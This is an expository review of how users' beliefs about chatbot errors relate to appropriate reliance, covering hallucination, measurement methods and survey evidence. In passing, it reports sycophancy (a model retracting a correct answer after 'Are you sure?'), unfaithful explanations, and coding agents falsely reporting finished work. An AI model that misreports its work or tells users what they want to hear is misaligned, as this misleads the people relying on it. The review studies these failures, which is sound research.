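# Which user beliefs about language model failures predict appropriate reliance

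## What users can believe about model errors, and what appropriate reliance means

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around them. Much of their output is right, but some is wrong, and the wrong parts usually read like the right ones. People who use a chatbot therefore have to keep deciding whether to act on what it gives them. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output. People make these decisions with beliefs about how often the models err, on which questions, what an error looks like, and why it happens. Some of these beliefs may help them decide well, while others may have no effect or make their decisions worse.

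Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation in order to cite it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular systems this question, none of which searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard as the university and 2005 as the year, and Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. The student would see only one of these answers, with a title that fits Kalai's field, a real university and a plausible year, and nothing in it would show that it was made up. The student could paste it into the bibliography, look it up in a library catalogue or leave it out.

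Lawyers have faced the same choice with more at stake. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing with citations that an AI system had made up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a public database that listed 1,434 such cases worldwide by mid-May 2026. Courts have tended to treat these filings as a professional's failure to check, not as an excusable fault of the tool.

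### How a language model produces text, and how it goes wrong

A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during pretraining until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that the output reads like a person's because people wrote that text. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on human judgements of which answers are better.

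Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that people use the model only through a product, which may add hidden instructions, search results, stored notes about the user or the ability to run commands. The basic process of picking tokens doesn't check claims against a source, though a product can add that check. Several recurring kinds of error, or failure modes, result from that process or from later training.

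Hallucination is plausible output that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Kalai and colleagues explain it statistically. A model can learn to spell well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none and dissertation titles hardly any, so it has to learn each one individually. A made-up title also has the same form as a real one. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

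Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one model has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that switch this refusal off. When the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person, the refusal may still switch off, and the model then invents details. A question about a much-published researcher's seldom-mentioned dissertation looks like such a case, though that is a guess.

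A model's wording can mislead users separately from its content, by expressing more certainty than the model's record on similar questions supports. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn." *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this overconfidence partly to the human raters used in later training, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

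Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", the model can become more likely to answer B, and if a user objects to a correct answer, the model may retract it. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu give the example of a chatbot that first gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then apologises and says it is in Australia after the user types "Are you sure?"

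Sycophancy now seems to have more causes than the training on human preferences that researchers have usually blamed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found it about as strong before preference training as after it in three open models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace models' tendency to agree with a claim in the question to pretraining, and their tendency to retract an answer when the user objects mainly to later training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds some pressure toward agreement in the preference data, but in particular places and not uniformly. Whatever the cause, a student who types "Are you sure?" gets a second output under the same pressure, so it can't serve as a check on the first.

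Many models also write out their reasoning before an answer, called a chain of thought, and will explain an answer on request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they worked together. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their trace of the computation instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. The answer was right, but the explanation was unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation can also hide where an error came from. Barez and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem with the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" added to it. A model may copy the 32 into its final step without mentioning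 that line.

The last failure mode is false reporting by agents, products in which a language model acts over many steps, such as editing files or running tests, and then reports on the work. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the task was to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but for some tables the code stopped before it reached the indexes. A user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes false reports, which must be checked against the agent's own record of what it did, from hallucinations, which must be checked against the input or the facts of the world.

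### Four kinds of belief

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system operates and what it will do. People form one for any system whose workings they cannot see. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites the example of undergraduates who pictured the internet as a huge information resource and had no sense of the infrastructure underneath. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a mental model of a chatbot includes the limits a user assumes its knowledge has and the failures the user expects. To find out which parts of a mental model help, one has to examine each belief separately.

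A general belief about error concerns how often models are wrong overall, such as "chatbots make mistakes". The student may hold this belief firmly and still have no reason to doubt this title more than any other answer. A student who acts on this belief alone becomes warier of every answer, including the right ones. The belief can help indirectly if it leads the student to look answers up, because looking them up shows which ones are wrong.

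Conditional beliefs are about where or when a model is likely to be wrong. A student might believe that a chatbot without web search will probably get an obscure dissertation title wrong and the capital of France right. The student can use this belief to decide which answer needs attention. But such beliefs go out of date, and they may not apply to a different product, such as a chatbot that searches a library catalogue.

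Users also hold cue beliefs, which are about the features of an answer that show whether it is right or wrong. For example, a user may believe that an exact title with a university and a year must come from a record somewhere. The three answers about Kalai's dissertation were that exact, and all of them were wrong. Passi and colleagues name fluency, length and speed among the features that users take as signs of accuracy.

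Finally, a mechanism belief is about how the model produces its answers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) mentions users who expect something like a database lookup. These users would find it hard to imagine the model inventing a dissertation, because a database search either finds a record or returns nothing. People who think of the model as "just autocomplete" may make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound answers too. Lin finds some truth in both views, and a product with a search tool does look some things up. A mechanism belief can also be useful without being accurate. For example, someone may think that chatbots agree with users only because developers trained them on human approval. Newer evidence suggests that this is at most part of the explanation, but that person is still right not to treat agreement as confirmation.

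### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction comes from research on automation such as autopilots and plant controllers, and AI researchers still use the paper's version of it. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it. People may also rely on systems they distrust, as when a student short of time pastes in a title from a chatbot. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues,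 2025) accordingly treats overreliance as a behaviour, whatever the person feels.

Automation research already had names for the two ways of getting this wrong: misuse and disuse, from a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See illustrate both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and put their benefits at risk. For language models the usual words are overreliance, which is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting output that is right. Passi and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a grid:

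| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The grid, like most studies, classifies each decision by its outcome, but there is a case for judging the person's policy for when to rely on the system instead. Passi and colleagues take an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI system 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the system has acted sensibly even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, yet the grid counts that occasion as overreliance. Beliefs can only give a person expectations, and even someone whose expectations are perfectly accurate will sometimes accept a wrong answer. The grid also treats each output as wholly right or wholly wrong, while a chatbot can easily give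 the right university but the wrong title.

Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In studies of chatbots, it usually means the match between how likely a person thinks an answer is to be right and how often such answers are right. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Trust is specific when it applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A general belief can be well calibrated on average without being specific, and conditional beliefs are one way to add specificity.

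### From belief to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues give the clearest account of the several steps between holding a belief and acting well on an answer. They define skepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking, and verification as checking it against another source. They distinguish trying to verify a response from succeeding in finding the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision.

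Users may become skeptical because of the output itself, such as when a title looks odd or conflicts with something they know. This output-based skepticism depends on cue beliefs and knowledge of the subject. Category-based skepticism depends on conditional beliefs, and it arises when users know that a type of content, such as citations or policy terms, is error-prone or that a mistake there would have serious consequences. A belief affects reliance through a series of steps, any of which can fail: the belief makes the user skeptical, the user tries to check the output, the check succeeds, and the user adjusts their reliance to the result.

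The student may know that chatbots invent references but not think of it while formatting a bibliography. Blanchard and colleagues note, from research on deception, that people who are busy with a task seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. The setting can also make doubt less likely, since customers have little reason to suspect what they read on a company's own website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

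The student may doubt a reference but not check it, if they have forty references and an hour left. A check can also fail. If the student asks the same chatbot whether the dissertation is real, the same process generates the answer, which may agree with whatever the question implied. If the student asks for an explanation, the chatbot may give one that doesn't reflect how it produced the reference. An outside search can mislead too if it confirms only that Kalai exists and works on machine learning, because the invented titles are consistent with both facts.

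Users can find an error and still rely too much on the rest of the answer. A student who finds that a dissertation's title is wrong may correct it but keep the chatbot's paragraph about the dissertation's contents. A poor check can also cause underreliance. If the catalogue is incomplete, the student may drop a genuine reference because it isn't listed.

People also skip steps between a belief and a decision. A student who knows Kalai's work may reject the wrong title on sight, without any view about chatbots. A student who rejects everything a chatbot produces will also leave it out, but would have left out the right title too. Both end up with the same bibliography as a student who checked the catalogue. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and few measured skepticism directly, so in most of this research the steps are still an inference.

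## How to test whether a belief predicts appropriate reliance

Suppose half of a group of chatbot users believe chatbots often invent references, and the other half have never heard of the problem. To learn whether the belief helps, a researcher has to observe how both halves respond to both right and wrong answers. Several common measures of reliance record only part of this.

### Measures of reliance

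The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's output. It counts people as relying on the model even when they would have given the same answer alone. To measure switch fraction, researchers have people answer first, then show them the model's answer and count how often they change to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, of which eight reported agreement and eight reported switches. They point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, people who described themselves as more reliant on an AI system also agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but they may have agreed more with its bad advice too.

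When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Weight of advice is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. Someone who first guessed 200, saw advice of 300 and settled on 250 would have a weight of 0.5. The advice would be wrong, but moving toward it would improve the estimate, so the researcher has to judge advice against the person's first guess. The measured rate of reliance also depends on the cut-off. In the estimation task, 80% of trials counted as reliance if any move toward the advice qualified, but only 33% did if the person had to adopt the advice almost completely.

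To get at appropriate reliance, researchers calculate acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers. These rates still mix people whom the model persuaded with people who already agreed with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore drop every case in which the model merely confirms the person's first answer. They compute two rates from the remaining cases:

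- Relative AI reliance: when the person was first wrong and the model right, how often the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: when the person was first right and the model wrong, how often the person kept the right answer.

In their experiment, 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words behind the system's prediction raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-only explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

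Studies that report these rates do not always count the same cases. On a question with five options, for example, the person and the model can give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas exclude such cases, while Bo and colleagues count switching to the model's answer as overreliance, because the new answer is also wrong.

Calculating either rate also requires an answer from the user before they see the model's response, and a student who asks a chatbot how to start a problem may not have one. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 315 quiz conversations between students and ChatGPT without using initial answers. They coded whether the response was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. These codes identify students who followed a wrong response,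 but not what those students would have answered on their own.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may accept few wrong answers because they can tell them from right ones, or because they accept few answers of any kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each answer looks more or less right to the person, and that they accept every answer that looks better than some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions from right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a d' of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold.

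Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both from the two acceptance rates:

d' = z(acceptance rate for right answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting them. If a person accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, z is infinite for that group. This happens often in tests with few wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted in each group and 1 to the number of answers in the group. A person who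 accepts none of five wrong answers then gets a rate of 0.5/6, or about 8%.

Three hypothetical users each judge 100 answers, 70 of them right. User A is trusting, user B is suspicious of everything, and user C knows where the model fails. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. For the last two columns, we assume that the users keep the same acceptance rates with a better and a worse model.

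| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d' | Good decisions, model 70% right | Model 95% right | Model 30% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User A** | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 75 | 87.5 | 55 |
| **User B** | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| **User C** | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 84 | 89 | 76 |
| **Accepting everything** | 100% | 100% | 0 | 70 | 95 | 30 |

A accepts 63 of the 70 right answers and rejects 12 of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 75 good decisions. B accepts 49 of the right answers and rejects 21 of the wrong ones, which makes 70. The two are almost equally sensitive, but B is more suspicious and so rejects nine more wrong answers than A, along with 14 more right ones.

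Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 95% of the time, A makes 87.5 good decisions and B makes 70. If it is right 30% of the time, A makes 55 and B still makes 70. They make the same number when it is right 60% of the time. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects of the belief that "chatbots make mistakes" and both be correct, if one used a strong model and the other a weak one.

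*Measuring the Human Contribution* also gives a formula for the best threshold. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should reject an answer only if the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a factor greater than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is about 2.3 for the model that is right 70% of the time, 19 for the better model and 0.4 for the worse one. With the 70% model, A's threshold is almost ideal for someone with A's sensitivity. Being more suspicious or more trusting would gain A less than one good decision in 100, so A can improve only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

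C does this without spotting a mistake in any particular answer. Suppose 28 of the 100 answers are citations and only seven of those are right. If C rejects all 28 and accepts the other 72, of which 63 are right, C ends up with the rates in the table. A conditional belief can therefore raise sensitivity by itself, provided it is true of the model. If the developers fix the citations, the same belief makes C reject 28 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues note that only systematic errors can help people in this way. If errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, the best policy is to follow the model on every answer if it does better than the person on average, and on none if it does worse.

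Real users may be further from C than from A or B. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets in which people received AI advice about such things as skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. The advice was right 77% of the time, and most of it came from systems other than language models. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and took too little advice overall.

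### The product of belief and correctness

A researcher who has belief scores for many users can test whether sensitivity rises with the belief. For every answer, the data must show whether the user accepted it, whether it was right (1) or wrong (0), and how strongly the user held the belief. The researcher then fits this regression:

z(probability of accepting) = b₀ + b₁ × belief + b₂ × right + b₃ × (belief × right)

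For a wrong answer the last two terms are zero, so b₁ is the effect of the belief on accepting wrong answers. For a right answer the effect is b₁ + b₃, so b₃, the coefficient of the product term, is the difference between the two effects. Subtracting the equation for wrong answers from the one for right answers gives the sensitivity, d' = b₂ + b₃ × belief. Sensitivity therefore rises by b₃ with each unit of belief, so b₃ measures selectivity.

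Suppose group A holds neither of two beliefs, group B holds one, and group C holds the other. Groups B and C each accept 30% of wrong answers, while group A accepts 60%, so b₁ is −0.78 for both beliefs. In a study that showed participants only wrong answers, each belief would appear to cut overreliance in half. The beliefs differ in the coefficient of the product term, b₃, which is 0.02 for group B's belief and 0.78 for group C's.

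Small product terms need care because they depend on the scale. In raw percentages, B's acceptance rate is 30 points lower than A's for wrong answers and 20 points lower for right ones, which looks like 10 points of selectivity. In the more common logistic regression, which uses log-odds instead of z, B's product term is slightly negative, about −0.1. C's is clearly positive on all three scales. Ratios have a similar problem. Bo and colleagues divide the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, which gives 1.5 for A and 2.3 for B in this example, although B is hardly more sensitive and makes fewer good decisions with the 70% model. Readers can check such cases only if a study reports both acceptance rates.

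*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) applies the same test to explanations rather than beliefs. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (product term 0.14, standard error 0.17). The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although the standard error is large enough that they may have helped modestly.

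Even a clear product term does not show how the belief and the behaviour are connected. People who know a subject well may have learned where chatbots fail in it, but they may also recognise wrong answers without using that belief. The researcher can add a measure of subject knowledge to the regression, such as the accuracy of people's first answers. The regression also needs the product of that measure and correctness, because knowledge may itself make people more selective. An experiment that changes the belief at random separates its effect from that of knowledge better. A study has to record skepticism and checking separately to find out whether the belief affected behaviour through either of them.

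### Measuring the belief

A belief that people report after the task may result from the task. Someone who catches three invented references will say afterwards that chatbots invent references, and in a regression that belief would then appear to predict catches that came before it. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, measured trust only after participants had classified all 16 reviews, so the ratings may partly reflect how well participants thought they had done.

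Asking people about their beliefs before a task can change how they behave during it. A question about invented references can remind them to look for some, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' review suggests that busy people seldom doubt a statement unprompted. A researcher could ask in a separate session some days earlier, or ask a random half of the participants only after the task and see whether the two halves behave differently.

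*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person's prior belief about how likely the AI is to be right from their posterior belief, which also takes into account the case at hand and the AI's recommendation. People can have an accurate prior and still judge individual answers badly. A survey before the task can measure the prior. Calibration studies usually collect a confidence rating for each answer, which is closer to the posterior, and may summarise the gap between confidence and accuracy as expected calibration error.

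The test questions must also be ones where the belief could make a difference. If an experimenter spreads wrong answers evenly over citations and everything else, C's belief about citations will look useless. Many experimenters also choose how often the model errs. Bo and colleagues showed right and wrong advice equally often on their law school admission questions. This lets them measure both rates well, but provides little evidence of how many good decisions the same people would make at the model's natural error rate. Someone who knew that natural rate would have been miscalibrated in the experiment.

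### Advice without a correct answer

These tests require someone to know which answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that questions about relationships or careers often have no right answer, and that a user may accept a chatbot's argument while rejecting its recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same difficulty for moral advice and cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This makes agreement a weaker sign of appropriate reliance, especially when the model is sycophantic.

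Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. When a user follows the model, reliance is appropriate if the user reaches the desired result and overreliance if not. Underreliance occurs when a user does not rely on the model and fails where following it would have worked. Researchers cannot observe that last condition for a single person, but they can estimate it by comparing groups with and without the advice. Outcomes may also take weeks to appear, and bad advice sometimes turns out well. Researchers can instead have experts rate pieces of advice as sound or unsound and use those ratings in place of correctness in the regression. The test then shows whether a belief brings people closer to the experts' judgments, which is a weaker claim.

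With open-ended writing, researchers can at least measure how much of the output people adopt. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) compared the wording, structure and sentiment of 47 participants' texts with those of AI suggestions. They had checked all the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so high overlap shows influence but isn't by itself evidence of overreliance.

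### Scoring reliance by expected loss

Guo and colleagues reject the definition of appropriate reliance behind most of these measures. Researchers often find that people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. The same researchers then attribute the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition calls overreliance. The definition also treats a mistake the same whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely.

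Guo and colleagues would instead compare a person's score with the score an ideal reasoner could get from the same information. This is close to what Fok and Weld call strategy-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which judges a person's policy instead of the outcome. Guo and colleagues also calculate the score the ideal reasoner would get if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the constrained ideal score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

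A general belief about error seems likely to affect mainly reliance loss, and conditional and cue beliefs mainly discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three earlier experiments suggests that discrimination can matter much more. In one of these experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to overrely. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews fits this division less well. People who were told the AI's overall accuracy had less discrimination loss than people who were shown a heatmap of influential words, and similar reliance loss. Information about how often a system errs may therefore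 sometimes help people decide when to follow it.

The ideal reasoner's performance is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. Guo and colleagues' main figures use an upper bound that in effect lets the reasoner know the outcomes in the data. Discrimination loss can therefore include errors that nobody could have foreseen. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate.

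Expected loss also includes the effort of checking, which acceptance rates leave out. A check is worth making if the chance that it prevents a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake, exceeds the loss from checking. Suppose accepting a wrong answer loses 10 units, and a check loses 2 and always finds the error. Someone who knows only that 30% of answers are wrong expects each check to prevent a loss of 3 units, and so checks all 100 answers for a total loss of 200. User C knows that citations are wrong 75% of the time and other answers 12.5% of the time, so C expects a check to prevent a loss of 7.5 units on a citation and 1.25 on any other answer. C checks only the 28 citations, losing 56 units, and accepts nine wrong answers among the rest, losing 90, for a total loss of 146.

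C did better than the person who checked everything, even though that person has perfect acceptance rates and C has nine cases of overreliance. If a wrong answer causes a loss of 100 units, as it might in a court filing, both should check everything, and C's extra knowledge doesn't reduce the loss. Under this scoring, the regression's outcome would be the user's total loss, including the time spent checking. A belief would count as useful only if it reduced that loss, and the same belief could be useful for one task and worthless for another.

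Checking is often not worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) had language models act as the decision-maker in 74 scenarios with an unreliable partner, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to verify. In one of these, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models ran it. People also seem to take the consequences of a mistake into account, at least roughly. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a mistake would matter, as in an email to a boss, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet.

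Small payoffs make laboratory results harder to interpret. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses on top of $1.28, so someone who accepted a doubtful answer to save effort may have chosen sensibly, and might well check the same answer before sending it to a client. An experimenter can set the payoffs and score people against them, but outside the laboratory a researcher seldom knows how much a mistake would harm the user or how much the user's time is worth.

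## What surveys and interviews show users believe about model errors

Surveys, questionnaires and online posts show what people believe about chatbots, and sometimes how they say they act on those beliefs, but not whether the same people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### How users think a chatbot produces an answer

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the published responses to the questions about how chatbots work. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked what the AI is doing when it responds, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 28% chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% chose following a script of prewritten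 responses, and 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% choosing the database.

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". Someone choosing at random would pick prediction a quarter of the time, so many of the 28% who chose it may have picked it by luck. Chance doesn't explain why the database answer was so popular, but some people had a reason to choose it, because a chatbot with a search tool does look things up. The word "guessing" may also have put off people who knew roughly how the models work but thought the description unfair.

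When asked about training, only 39% of respondents said that AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text. More than half thought that people had put in the rules or answers by hand, with 33% saying that programmers had written rules for it and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

Some people also attribute motives to chatbots. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a poll of 353 American adults from September 2025, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, and 47% said it doesn't. People who think chatbots have intentions might see an invented reference as a lie and look for signs of dishonesty in an answer instead of asking whether the model could have learned the fact.

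Users express more mixed ideas in answer to open questions than in multiple choice. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi for examples of hallucination, how they identify it, and why it happens. Fifty-two answered the last question. Most explanations were about how models generate text, and over 40% of the comments in that group mentioned statistical prediction. But some students thought the model searches a store of knowledge for the closest match. Others blamed a bug, unclear prompts, or gaps and errors in the training data.

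The students answered online, in their own time and under their own names, and one mentioned doing "some research" first. Students may therefore have looked up some of the textbook explanations for the questionnaire, and those explanations may not guide how they use a chatbot.

### How often users expect errors

The Searchlight poll also included a question about what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) chose the right meaning, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question tests vocabulary, and someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may never have heard the word for it. The result therefore may not support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but the gap is well within the poll's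 margin of error.

When polls ask directly about accuracy, many people express doubt. In a 2024 AP-NORC poll, only 8% of Americans thought chatbots' results were always or often based on facts, according to The Daily PAC's *Most Americans Don't Trust AI-Powered Election Information* (2024). Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) polled over 10,000 Americans and found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Inaccurate information was among the main reasons they gave in their own words.

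People use chatbots despite such doubts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. In it, 49% used chatbots, whereas in the summer of 2024, 33% had ever used one. Of the users, 86% used them to search for information and 42% to get medical advice. Some 58% said chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said chatbots hurt it.

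Pew asked about distrust of chatbots' accuracy only as a reason for not using them. Among non-users, 45% called it a major reason and 30% a minor one, though more cited lack of interest (60%) or privacy (54%) as a major reason. These responses connect a general belief about error with the decision to avoid chatbots altogether, but they don't show how users decide which chatbot answers to rely on. They also suggest that studies of users miss many of the most doubtful people. If so, users differ less in this belief than the public does, which makes any relation between the belief and reliance harder to detect.

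People who have seen a model hallucinate don't necessarily trust it less. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, with four multiple-choice and eleven open questions. Of the respondents, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had experienced one. On the question of how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one.

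Some of the large losses of trust happened during the survey itself. The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and one participant wrote that seeing it made them feel insecure about every answer they had ever received from AI. This is the least useful kind of general belief about model errors. Another participant had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

### Does the database belief lead to overreliance?

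Mishra argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it more than they should. Many writers on AI literacy make the same inference, because someone who expects a lookup has little reason to suspect that a precise answer is invented.

If the inference is right, people who hold the database belief should accept more wrong answers than people who know the subject equally well but don't hold it. The difference should be largest for names, dates and titles, which people would expect a database to contain, and small for essays or advice. Teaching people that chatbots predict text should then lead them to accept fewer invented facts. If their acceptance of right answers fell just as much, the lesson would have reduced their reliance on chatbots without making them more selective.

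The Searchlight poll can't test any of this because it didn't give respondents answers to accept or reject. The closest thing to direct support comes from single comments. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they didn't check answers because they trusted that the information came "from valid Google sources". This is the reasoning Mishra has in mind, but it is one person's account of their own habits.

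Other evidence suggests that users can believe a model looks up answers in a database and still expect errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil found that students who pictured a database often added that the model makes something up when it can't find the answer there. Such a student would expect hallucinations, particularly on obscure topics. That expectation is useful and roughly correct, even though the student is wrong about the mechanism, because models do worst on facts that appear rarely in their training text. The same student might trust the model too much on well-covered topics, and Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that models can make factual errors there too.

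People may not think of databases as reliable, either. Several students thought that a model repeats mistakes from its data, and a participant in the German-language survey remarked that Google isn't always right. In a 2024 poll, only 8% called chatbots' results mostly factual, yet 45% chose the database in a 2025 poll. That would be odd if most people equated a database with verified facts. The two polls had different samples and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

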